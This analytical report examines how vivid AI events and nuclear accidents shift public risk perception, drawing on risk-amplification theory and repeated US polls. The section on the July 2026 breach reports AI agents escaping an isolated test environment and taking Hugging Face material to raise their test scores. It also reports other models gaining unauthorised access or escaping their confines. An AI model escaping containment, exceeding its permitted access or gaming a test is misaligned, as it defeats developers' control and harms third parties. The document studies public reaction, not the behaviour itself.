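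The study could not test whether news coverage makes people more afraid, because many of the students had probably never seen the coverage. It also relied on stated intentions and specialists' estimates of impact, and it compared average ratings of events, so it has the same limits as the early studies that compared hazards.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation in public acceptance*, did vary the message. Their 491 participants read about an AI system for health advice in a version that emphasised either its convenience or its errors and the danger of relying on it too much. Emphasising the danger raised perceived risk but, on average, did not change people's attitudes towards using the system or their intention to use it. Alarming coverage may therefore make people see more danger without producing the next response in the framework.

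### How a signal fades or never starts

Kasperson and colleagues noted that the public took little interest in radon gas in homes, smoking and driving without a seat belt in the 1980s, although all three were serious, well-documented hazards. Some of this inattention is unavoidable, because nobody can pay attention to every danger. But a muted reaction doesn't show that a hazard is small. A study of the American opioid crisis, summarised in the 2022 review by Kasperson and colleagues, found that the public response stayed muted before 2011 while the warning signs grew, which allowed the crisis to become a national emergency.

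Information about a risk can be lost before it reaches the public. In 1984, American regulators assessed ethylene dibromide, a pesticide that also entered the air from leaded petrol. They knew petrol was a significant source of exposure, but they concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was worried about contamination there. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about the cancer risks from food and water but not the risk from air.

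An AI company can be an even stronger filter. OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face breach. After the company disclosed it, journalists had little to dramatise, and most participants in the Engagious focus groups still hadn't heard of the breach a few weeks later.

News of one danger can also crowd out news of another. *Media amplification under the floodlight* (Bryce, Dowling and colleagues, 2025) analysed 271,854 American news articles about risk published between 2000 and 2021 and found that Covid-19 reduced coverage of other risks. An AI incident during a war or an epidemic might therefore attract much less attention than it would in a quiet month.

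Audience members also weaken signals. In one experiment described in the 2022 review, people under stress reported less concern about a hypothetical risk and played it down when sharing information about it. Another study found that social media could amplify a risk among some audiences while attenuating it among others. A national poll might not show this pattern because the two changes would partly cancel out in the average.

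Even widespread public alarm often fades. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* reports that the perceived risk from genetically modified food seemed to fall as media coverage declined. *AGI imagined* predicts that AI will come to seem much less risky as people get used to it, have good experiences with it and see institutions adopt it, provided the feared harms don't occur. Americans' lasting dread of nuclear power is a reason to doubt this forecast.

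### When alarm feeds on itself

Alarm can also grow because people react to one another. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) defines an availability cascade as a self-reinforcing process in which a publicly expressed belief becomes more plausible as more people repeat it. The name comes from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

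People join a cascade for two reasons. Some take other people's apparent worry as evidence of danger, and others hide their doubts to stay socially acceptable. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists who try to start cascades to help their cause. Campaigners who release a film such as *Slaughterbots* to win support for a ban fit this description, although the label doesn't imply that they are wrong.

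In an invented example, ten colleagues see a frightening AI clip. Ana says at once that she is alarmed. Ben will say the same once he has heard one person say it, Chloe once she has heard two, and so on up to the tenth colleague, who needs to hear nine. Everyone ends up expressing alarm. If Ben instead needs to hear two people, nobody has heard enough to join Ana, and the alarm stops with her. The two groups are almost identical, so a survey beforehand would hardly distinguish them. If real alarm spreads this way, forecasting which clip will set it off widely may be very difficult, even with good data on public attitudes.

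The social amplification framework is much broader than the cascade theory. It includes institutions, media coverage, stigma and economic damage, and it applies to both growing and fading alarm. The cascade theory proposes one specific mechanism and, unlike the framework, emphasizes people who say things they don't believe. An anonymous survey might therefore find less alarm than people express in public. Alarm based on conformity could also collapse quickly once a few people admitted their doubts.

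Cascades can usefully draw attention to a neglected danger, but they can also lead to poor rules. To limit the harm, Kuran and Sunstein proposed better protecting civil servants from mass demands for regulatory change and creating an accessible scientific database so that people would depend less on popular beliefs.

### What happens when people retell a message

Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, studied how a message changes as it passes from person to person. They recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, around universities in Britain and Luxembourg. Seven chains of participants discussed nuclear energy and seven discussed food additives, which participants found less worrying. The first person in each chain read a balanced account of the topic's benefits and dangers, in four documents totaling about 1,500 words, then wrote a message for the second person.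 The second person read only that message and wrote a new one for the third, and so on.

After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches of three people. The sixth person in one branch received only the fifth person's message, while the sixth person in the other also received the four original documents. This tested whether balanced information could undo the effects of retelling.

Each time a message was retold, a statement in it had a 37% chance of disappearing in the nuclear chains and a 35% chance in the food chains. At a constant 37% loss, only about a tenth of the statements would survive five retellings (0.63⁵ ≈ 0.10). People also distorted more than 40% of statements and added new ones. None of these rates differed significantly between the topics.

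The messages also became more negative. Statements about dangers made up a larger share of all positive and negative statements from the fifth person onwards than among the first four. Over the whole experiment, 74% of these positive and negative statements were negative in the nuclear chains, compared with 65% in the chains about food.

Jagiello and Hills's results don't establish their conclusion that messages about the dreaded topic became negative faster. Although negativity rose significantly along the chains about nuclear energy and not along those about food, a direct test found no significant difference between the two trends (p = 0.62). The nuclear messages may instead have been more negative from early on. The topics also differ in many ways besides dread; for example, people writing about nuclear energy could draw on memories of Chernobyl.

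Reintroducing the original documents made people's messages more accurate. The sixth person distorted 20% of statements after reading them, compared with 61% without them, and included many more new statements. But in the nuclear chains, the documents did not significantly reduce the share of negative statements (p = 0.16), which remained well above its starting level. People apparently got more facts right while still selecting the frightening ones. The experiment had only seven nuclear chains and could easily have missed a moderate improvement, so it doesn't show that corrections are useless.

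Participants' own perception of the risk rose by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale. The rise was about the same for both topics, so dread did not make people's opinions change more. Opinions changed most among people who received very negative messages, and less among people who already knew more about the topic. Jagiello and Hills did not ask about support for regulation.

People can forward a viral video intact, unlike these messages, but they retell the explanation of who made it, how, and what it proves. Someone might share the rooftop fight unchanged but leave out Peterson's doubts about it. The experiment suggests that reposting his full analysis would correct some errors but might not change the tone of the conversation.

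### Amplified compared with what?

Critics object that the social amplification framework can explain any outcome after the fact. For example, we could say that the rooftop clip's drama and symbolism had amplified the risk if the clip had led to new AI laws, or that the media had attenuated the risk if everyone had ignored it. HSE (2001), a report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, found the framework useful for raising questions but unable to fully explain how different media affect people. The report also stressed that people actively combine news with their own experience and knowledge.

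The word "amplified" is also a problem because it seems to imply a correct level of concern. The sociologists Rip and Rayner raised this objection as soon as the framework appeared. A risk researcher repeats it in *It was like the Titanic*, a James Hutton Institute blog post, arguing that without a benchmark, calling a risk amplified is only an opinion that it gets too much attention. In 1988 Kasperson and colleagues explicitly denied that there is a "true" risk which society distorts. Yet they set out to explain strong reactions to risks that experts considered minor, which in practice makes the experts' assessment the benchmark.

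Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, so there is no agreed benchmark for judging whether public concern is too high or too low. Suppose the public puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, one expert puts it at 1% and another at 30%. Public concern is amplified relative to the first expert's estimate but attenuated relative to the second's. Describing the reaction to an AI demonstration as exaggerated therefore means siding with the experts who give lower estimates.

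Defenders reply that the framework was never meant to be a predictive theory. In their 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues present it as a way to combine evidence from psychology, sociology and media research and generate hypotheses that others can test. Some researchers have dropped the benchmark and instead study how each group in a dispute judges the others' reactions. Bryce and colleagues offer a more measurable alternative by comparing coverage of an event with the usual coverage of similar risks. They found 14 events that stood out. Researchers can use this method to show that coverage was unusually heavy without claiming that it was excessive.

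These are reasonable replies, but they mean researchers can't use the framework to forecast the effect of a new demonstration. They could try to improve on this by rating each new AI clip for dispute, drama and symbolism on the day it appears, predicting how far concern will spread, and checking the predictions later.

### What happens to AI demonstrations in the feed

Expert disputes may affect public alarm about AI differently than the framework suggests. A reactor still exists while experts argue about its safety, so the public still has something to fear. A dispute about an AI clip, such as the one Peterson raised about the rooftop fight, may be over whether the ability exists at all. There is less reason for this doubt when a company admits to an incident.

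Audiences may also suspect that a demonstration is marketing. Kasperson and colleagues noted that people consider the source when they judge a message, and that they believe a press release from the nuclear industry less than a statement by an independent scientist. AI companies have an obvious interest in impressing people, and they also promote their product's capabilities when they warn that those capabilities are dangerous. A researcher quoted by UC Davis says that the companies developing AI create much of the public content about it, although they have a stake in how governments regulate them. However, no known study has measured how often viewers dismiss an AI demonstration as marketing.

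Alarming demonstrations also compete with a lot of cheerful AI content. Free Systems' *Memes > Doom* used language models to transcribe and sort about 25,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2026, which had more than two billion views in total. Content that embraced AI exceeded content that rejected it by about three to one, though it is unclear whether this ratio counts videos or views. The topic shares below are weighted by views.

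| Videos embracing AI | Share | Videos rejecting AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memes and effects | 43% | Theft of creative work | 22% |
| Careers and productivity | 25% | Deepfakes and misinformation | 19% |
| Creative tools | 15% | Job losses | 13% |
| Education | 8% | General hostility to AI | 13% |
| Companionship | 4% | Existential risk | 8% |
| Scientific breakthroughs | 1% | Energy and data centres | 6% |

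If the three-to-one ratio also refers to views, existential-risk videos accounted for about 2% of all views in the sample (8% of one quarter), and memes and effects for about 32% (43% of three quarters). One existential-risk video paired experts' warnings about Mythos, an Anthropic model reputed to be too dangerous to release, with footage of Ultron, a robot villain from superhero films. Its maker added a symbol to the warnings, much as the framework describes.

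The ratio doesn't measure public opinion. Free Systems found the videos by searching for words linked to positive or negative views of AI, so other search terms could have given a different balance. A video of dancing pandas counted as embracing AI even if nobody in it mentioned the technology, and some viewers may have watched only to mock it. News coverage has a different balance. According to *The guarded engagement loop*, a study of global media found that most headlines about AI were neutral, but negative ones outnumbered positive ones.

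Recommendation systems promote posts that hold attention, whether or not they frighten people. Kasperson and colleagues wrote in their 2022 review that people are more likely to share stories that inspire fear, disgust or surprise, and that platforms profit from moral outrage. But harmless entertainment is profitable too. Tang and Wikström, communication researchers at Queensland University of Technology, point out that AI-made videos of pets dancing or riding motorcycles have drawn tens of millions of views, and that platforms earn advertising money as long as people keep scrolling.

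Such videos are also cheap to produce in bulk. AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* tracked 354 accounts that post large amounts of material to improve their chances of going viral. They had produced more than 43,000 videos, almost all made with AI, and attracted over 4.5 billion views. Even if each viewer is more likely to share a frightening clip than a funny one, frightening clips might therefore still make up a tiny part of what people see of AI.

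## Has opinion moved after striking AI events?

American opinion of AI had already become more negative by March 2026, four months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Polls show little sign that the breach sped up the change. More people now name AI as a priority for government, but that rise may also have begun before the breach. Support for regulation made a much larger jump earlier, among local politicians, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

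### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

ChatGPT was a product showcase in which anyone with a browser could try a language model for themselves. Few researchers had asked useful questions before its release, but *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed 524 elected officials of American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and asked 504 officials the same questions a year later.

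The officials' support for regulation rose 18 points to 74%, about three times the largest gap that sampling error alone would normally produce between surveys of this size. Republicans moved furthest, from 43% to 68%. The officials also became gloomier about AI's overall impact up to 2100. In 2022, 37% expected it to be positive and 35% negative; by 2023, 22% expected it to be positive and 55% negative. Their expectations of particular effects hardly changed, so they seem to have grown uneasy about AI in general without becoming convinced of any specific harm.

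It is harder to say whether ChatGPT caused this, because the researchers couldn't rule out other influences. OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chatbot all came out between the two surveys. The number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, and state legislators introduced another 191, several times as many as the year before. A county commissioner may have been following her party and profession as much as reacting to ChatGPT. But many analysts attribute the increase in legislation to ChatGPT. If they are right, the legislation was one of the ways ChatGPT changed officials' minds.

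The researchers expected support to jump again after further big advances in AI. Support among the general public has less room to rise, because 69% of American adults already told the Quinnipiac University Poll in April 2025 that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

The unease of 2023 also seems to have faded for a while. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who said AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. These surveys have no 2022 figure, so we can't tell from them whether ChatGPT raised concern in the first place. But concern fell over two years in which AI became much more capable, so impressive progress does not automatically make people more worried.

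### The breach and the warnings of September 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an unusually automated cyberattack had hit its systems. According to Booth, AI agents had carried out thousands of actions over a weekend, and the company had gone to the police before it knew whose agents they were. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software, in an environment it believed was well isolated. The models escaped onto the internet and took material from Hugging Face that helped them score higher on the test.

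Observers called this the first real case of AI escaping its developers' control. It had the main features of both dread and novelty, because the developers had lost control and outsiders couldn't tell how long the agents had been running.

Companies had disclosed similar incidents before news of the breach. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access during internal use. A researcher had received an email from the model while eating lunch in a park. On July 20, the day before OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down another internal system that had escaped its confines. One of its employees told Booth that related incidents had been happening "for a while". Laws in California and New York require companies to report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths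 or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. For smaller incidents, polls can therefore measure the reaction only to those that companies or their victims choose to reveal.

In September, warnings came from inside the industry. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction, and that public attention to AI risk had surged. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, according to Digital Market Reports. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and that President Trump objected that China would gain an advantage.

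Pollsters responded within days. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported on September 16 that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Two days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it. At the end of the month, 64% of adults in an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

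Single polls like these measure opinion after the warnings but can't show whether it had changed. They may also measure opinion when it is at a peak, since news organisations tend to commission polls about a subject while it is in the news.

### Which polls can we compare?

If another pollster's earlier survey is used as the missing baseline, the choice of survey determines whether concern appears to have risen or fallen. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59% of respondents to a Fox News poll in January 2026 said AI was moving too quickly. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. The 64% in September is five points above the January figure and seven points below the May figure.

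Small differences in wording can easily produce gaps of this size. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In one Pew Research Center survey, 37% did. This helps explain why 39% of Americans told Gallup in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, while 55% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that it would do so in their daily lives. Gallup's question let people answer that AI does equal harm and good, and 52% chose that answer.

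Only identical questions from the same pollster can reveal a trend, and Our World in Data notes that such series on AI are rare. Even then, chance can produce a difference. If two simple random samples of n₁ and n₂ people come from a population in which a share p holds some opinion, the two results will differ by less than

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂)

in 95% of cases. For two samples of 1,000 and an opinion that half the population holds, this is

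1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4 percentage points. A smaller change could easily be noise.

In real polls, a change has to be larger than that to be detectable. Pollsters give extra weight to the answers of groups that are underrepresented in their samples, which makes the results less precise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center calculates that weighting multiplied the variance of its summer 2026 survey by 1.67. This multiplies the margin by the square root of 1.67, about 1.29, so 4.4 points becomes 5.7. To detect a two-point change, each poll would need about 8,000 people.

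News reports often overlook sampling error. RealClearPolling writes that Americans increasingly doubt the federal government's ability to regulate AI, citing a drop in the share expressing confidence from 39% in 2023 to 36% in 2026. With samples of the usual size, a three-point difference is no evidence of a change.

### What the repeated questions show

The table below includes only questions that a pollster asked at least twice. It draws on the polls already mentioned, Boudreau's *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026), a report for Navigator Research, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The last column shows whether OpenAI's July 21 disclosure fell between the two readings. Gallup gives only the year of its readings, and Rutgers University's interviews ran from July 5 to August 1, so they began before the disclosure and ended after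 it.

| What people said | Poll | Earlier | Later | Change in points | Breach in between? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | +11 | No |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | Quinnipiac University Poll | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | +14 | No |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University Poll | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) | +5 | No |
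| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 65.4% (Feb.–March 2026) | 67.9% (June–July 2026) | +2.5 | No |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 41.9% (Feb.–March 2026) | 39.5% (June–July 2026) | −2.4 | No |
| Oppose new data centres nearby | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 48.9% (Feb.–March 2026) | 60.6% (June–July 2026) | +11.8 | No |
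| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | +8 | Unclear |
| Angry about AI | Rutgers University | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (July–Aug. 2026) | +11 | Partly |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (Sept. 2026) | −2 | Yes |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | 60% (Dec. 2025) | 66% (Oct. 2026) | +6 | Yes |
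| AI is a priority for the president and Congress | Boudreau | 7% (Dec. 2025) | 16% (Sept. 2026) | +9 | Yes |
| View AI unfavourably | Boudreau | 41% (Dec. 2025) | 51% (Sept. 2026) | +10 | Yes |
| Liberals concerned that AI could end humanity | YouGov | 42% (2023) | 61% (Sept. 2026) | +19 | Yes |
| Conservatives concerned that AI could end humanity | YouGov | 45% (2023) | 44% (Sept. 2026) | −1 | Yes |

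The Annenberg changes come from unrounded figures.

Expectations of harm rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, more than twice the change that chance would normally produce. Part of the rise came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% while the share expecting more good than harm fell by only four points. The five-point rise in the share wanting more regulation is less certain. The margin of error for that comparison is about four points after weighting, and because the pollster rounds its figures, the unrounded rise could be as small as four points.

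Support for regulation changed little between the two Annenberg surveys, the second of which ended two days before OpenAI's disclosure. These surveys are unusually informative because 1,241 people took part in both, so a change in who responded can't have hidden a change in opinion. Among those people, the share who thought the government had done too little rose by 3.4 points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 7.1). Support may have been rising slowly before the breach, but the results are also consistent with no change.

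The Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026 provides the best before-and-after evidence on whether the breach changed how much harm people expect from AI. By then the public had heard the warnings, and news of the breach had reached them too, if it ever did. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, two points fewer than in March. If the earlier rise had continued at the same pace, the figure would have reached about 61%. Assuming the September sample was about as precise as the March one, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of seven points to a rise of three. The poll would therefore have detected a ten-point rise in response to the events, but not a rise of two or three points.

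That question is a poor test of whether people fear catastrophe, because someone can become convinced that AI might escape human control and still expect it to be useful at work. The same September poll asked about threats to human survival, but there is no March figure to compare with it. However, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports on a poll from September 18 to 21, offers some evidence that concern did rise. Perhaps the warnings made people more worried about catastrophe without changing their view of AI in everyday life.

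Even in September, though, 52% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll said people using AI to harm humanity concerned them more than autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents, the kind of threat involved in the breach.

Navigator Research's question about regulation is the only one in the table that measures support for rules both before and after the breach. Support rose six points, just more than the margin of error of about five and a half points for a change between two weighted samples of 1,000. But the rise took place over ten months, and support would have gained a little over four points in that time even without the breach if it had kept growing at the rate of the earlier rise from 69% to 74%. The two pollsters asked different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it leaves little of the increase to attribute to the events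 of July and September.

Salience changed the most in relative terms. The share of people naming AI as a priority for the president and Congress rose from 7% to 16%, far more than the margin of error. AI still trailed far behind the cost of living, which 60% named, as Boudreau reports. This fits the idea that striking events make people think about AI more without changing what they want done about it. But the first reading dates from December 2025, and many other things also put AI in the news in the following months.

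### Jobs, electricity bills and party lines

The fastest change in the table was in opposition to new data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Opposition rose by almost 12 points between the two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys, before the breach. On Navigator Research's question, opposition to a local data centre went from 32% in December to 58% in September. People's main worries were higher energy costs and scarce water, not machines escaping control. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 72% of opponents cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use.

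These grievances may have affected views of AI itself. Boudreau found AI least popular in the Midwest and the South, where companies are building most of the data centres, and much less popular in rural areas than in cities. Those places differ from the rest of the country in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, someone worried about a higher electricity bill can tell a pollster that she dislikes AI and wants more regulation without having seen a frightening demonstration.

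Worry about jobs also grew early. The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs had reached 70% by March 2026, and the share of employed people concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete had risen from 21% to 30% in a year. Young adults became especially pessimistic. Gallup found that 47% of people aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good in 2026, up from 27% in 2024. Demonstrations may have contributed by showing people what AI can do, but layoffs, hiring freezes and ordinary experience at work also contributed.

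These causes can be impossible to separate in a single person. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that losing his job was his main concern about AI, and said he could picture self-driving trucks on the interstate around the clock. He also brought up *The Terminator*. If a pollster asked him whether AI was developing too fast, his answer would not show whether he had his job or the film in mind.

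Political leaders offer their own interpretations of AI events. Since 2023, concern that AI could end humanity has risen by 19 points among liberals and not at all among conservatives, according to YouGov. Both groups lived through the same demonstrations and incidents, so if those events were frightening enough by themselves, we would expect some movement among conservatives too. The difference suggests that people's reactions depend on whom they trust and which news they follow. Liberals may also have become more worried because a president they oppose is now in charge of AI policy.

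Rutgers University found that overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at 46% between late 2024 and summer 2026 because large, opposite shifts in the two parties cancelled out. Confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The parties differ much less over regulation than over risk. 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, while 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in September, according to YouGov.

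AI had received comparatively little attention in party politics. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) found that 22% of both Democrats and Republicans thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Donald Trump, while only 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans thought so about immigration. By autumn, data centres had become prominent in major midterm races. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) reports that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails for AI, which gave candidates a reason to raise the subject. A voter interviewed in late September might have been responding to a campaign advertisement as easily as to a resignation letter.

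### Isolating the effect of the breach

Pollsters had already measured a souring of opinion by March 2026, before the breach and the resignations, so neither can have caused it. Changes in opinion across the summer give only a rough upper limit on the effect of these events, because those changes also include the effects of everything else that happened.

A small overall change could also hide a large effect on the few people who paid attention. Most members of the focus groups that discussed the breach in August had not heard of it. If, for example, a third of American adults had heard of it and the news raised support for regulation among them by nine points, national support would rise by only three points, too little for any of these polls to detect.

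Researchers could learn more from an existing Rutgers University survey of 5,154 people. It ran for four weeks, and OpenAI's disclosure came a little after the halfway point. The published figures pool all the answers, but researchers could compare people who answered before July 21 with those who answered afterwards. Both groups would have seen nearly the same news about jobs and data centres, so that news would explain little of any difference between them. If answers arrived at a steady rate, the first group would have about 2,900 people and the second 2,200, enough to detect a change of around three to four points in support for strict regulation, even after weighting.

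The comparison would have two weaknesses. The survey recruited volunteers online to fill quotas for age, sex, race and region, and people who sign up in the last week may differ from those who sign up in the first. The comparison would also cover only the first 12 days, when many respondents would not yet have heard the news.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center could provide a longer view by asking its panel the same questions again. It surveyed more than 1,200 people twice before the disclosure, which would help separate a reaction to the breach from an existing trend. Asking each person whether they had heard of the breach would also help, although people who follow AI news closely probably held different views to begin with.

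### Outside the United States

Other countries offer another comparison, because people there heard the same warnings from AI companies without an American election campaign. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in September 2026, after a week of warnings about AI. If worry rose in Britain and the United States at about the same time, the midterms can't be the whole explanation. But Britons also worry about their jobs, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the warnings.

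Most international surveys have asked their questions only once. In June 2026 the British research firm Public First published a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Japan and Nigeria. According to GZERO Media (2026), just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. The poll came out a month before the breach, so repeating it would show whether concern rose by similar amounts in countries with very different politics, labour markets and numbers of data centres.

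## What did vivid nuclear events do to public support?

Nuclear accidents turned some people against new power plants, but support in the United States fell most during a period with no major accident. A television film about nuclear war reached up to 100 million Americans but did little to change their views on policy. Pollsters have asked about nuclear power for half a century, so they can track opinion for years after a frightening event. Nobody can yet do this for OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face.

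### Three Mile Island and the slow turn against reactors

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost coolant, and part of its core melted. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty*, a 1984 report to Congress, notes that people nearby received far less radiation from the accident than they get in a year from natural and medical sources. But the governor advised pregnant women and young children to leave the area, and officials gave conflicting accounts of the danger.

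The table shows whether Americans favoured building more nuclear plants. The figures come from ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011). Those up to 1980 are from polls that Harris conducted alone or with ABC News.

| Date of poll | Favour | Oppose | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1976 | 61% | 22% | |
| April 15, 1979 | 44% | 43% | 18 days after Three Mile Island |
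| May 1979 | 52% | 42% | |
| November 1980 | 47% | 47% | |
| April 1983 | 27% | 65% | |
| January 1985 | 26% | 67% | |
| April 30, 1986 | 28% | 68% | 4 days after Chernobyl |
| May 19, 1986 | 19% | 78% | 23 days after Chernobyl |
| March 1990 | 22% | 76% | |
| June 2005 | 34% | 64% | |
| July 2008 | 44% | 53% | |
| April 2011 | 33% | 64% | 5 weeks after Fukushima |

Opposition roughly doubled between 1976 and April 1979, but some of the rise came before the Three Mile Island accident. Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls, gives a baseline closer to the accident, from Harris polling in which supporters of new plants outnumbered opponents by 26 points. Just after the accident, their lead was one point. It was 19 points by August, but opponents twice took the lead in the autumn, when a presidential commission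 published its report on the accident. By January 1980 supporters were ahead again by 12 points, so they had regained about half of their lost lead in nine months.

The Three Mile Island accident barely changed public views on nuclear safety. The share of people calling nuclear plants "not so safe" rose only two points between October 1978 and April 1979. The review suggests that people interpreted the accident according to what they already believed. Supporters could point out that the emergency systems had worked and nobody was hurt, while critics thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe. In a Cambridge Reports poll cited in HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, 42% said the accident made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and just as many said it had no effect.

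People were much more willing to demand safer plants than to give up nuclear power. Depending on the poll, between 67% and 75% approved of a temporary halt to new plants until safety questions were answered, but only 15% to 20% wanted to close every plant permanently. Only about a quarter would object to the government licensing more plants if it insisted on better safety standards. The review found that pollsters could shift opposition by 40 points by changing how much assurance of safety the question contained.

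Gallup asked whether the country should cut back nuclear operations until it had stricter regulations. Agreement rose from 40% in 1976 to 66% just after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, then fell to 55% in 1980. That fall suggests that part of the increase was a temporary reaction. The rest may have been a lasting effect of the accident, or it may have built up between 1976 and 1979. Opposition to a plant in the respondent's own area may also have grown before the accident. It rose from 45% to 60% between the same two Gallup polls, but Harris had already found 56% opposed five months before the accident.

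Support for more plants collapsed later, falling 20 points between November 1980 and April 1983, although the United States had no accident of similar prominence in that period. A change of pollster may have exaggerated the fall. Cambridge Reports, which asked its own question throughout, recorded a slower decline, but by 1983 it too found only about a third in favour and more than half opposed.

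Experts disagree about what caused the change in public support. Eugene Rosa, a sociologist who analysed 26 years of polls, linked much of it to the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*. Bisconti Research, which polls on nuclear energy for sponsors, emphasises in *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* that by 1982 people saw no need for new plants. The Office of Technology Assessment points to soaring construction costs, bad management and further mishaps, such as the rupture of steam generator tubes at the Ginna plant in January 1982. It also cites some evidence that people saw these mishaps and Three Mile Island as forerunners of a disaster that could kill thousands. If so, Three Mile Island had a delayed effect by making later failures more alarming, which a before-and-after poll in 1979 could not have detected.

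### What Chernobyl added

On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, in what was by far the world's worst nuclear accident up to then. *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, Rosa's 2001 article for physicists, says the accident ended years of ambivalence among Americans and crystallised opposition. But IEEE Spectrum, describing his analysis around the same time, reported that the accident had little effect on American opinion.

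The polls in the table support parts of both accounts. Two-thirds of Americans already opposed new plants in 1983, so Chernobyl didn't create the majority against them. Opposition hadn't changed four days after the explosion, when the Soviet authorities had released little information. But it rose ten points in the next three weeks, and four years later it was still at 76%. This increase lasted longer than the one after Three Mile Island, perhaps because people died and fallout crossed borders, or because fewer Americans still saw a need for new reactors.

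Bisconti Research disputes even this, reporting that confidence in plant safety rose after Chernobyl and that favourable opinion dipped slightly before recovering by the autumn. Its question is about using nuclear energy, not building more plants, and the two questions can get very different answers. In 1983, when only 27% of Americans favoured more plants, the firm found that 63% of men and 43% of women favoured nuclear energy. Someone could have wanted to keep the existing reactors running without wanting new ones.

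After Chernobyl, most Americans wanted stricter rules and fewer nuclear plants. In June 1986, 66% told Gallup that operations should be cut back until stricter regulations were in place, up from 55% in 1980, and 73% opposed a plant in their area. But the question about regulations also included cutting back operations, so someone who just disliked nuclear power could have agreed with it.

### Is the amount of coverage enough?

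The sociologist Allan Mazur argued that opposition to a technology grows as media coverage grows, even if the coverage is favourable. He reasoned that a prominent dispute between experts makes people uncertain, and uncertain people prefer caution. The social amplification framework includes a similar idea. As evidence, Mazur noted that opposition to nuclear power jumped after Three Mile Island, subsided within two months as journalists lost interest, and rose again when the presidential commission's report revived coverage.

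He also drew on an older American controversy over adding fluoride to drinking water. People who had heard arguments on both sides were more likely to oppose fluoridation than people who had heard neither, and the towns with the most heated debates were the most likely to vote it down.

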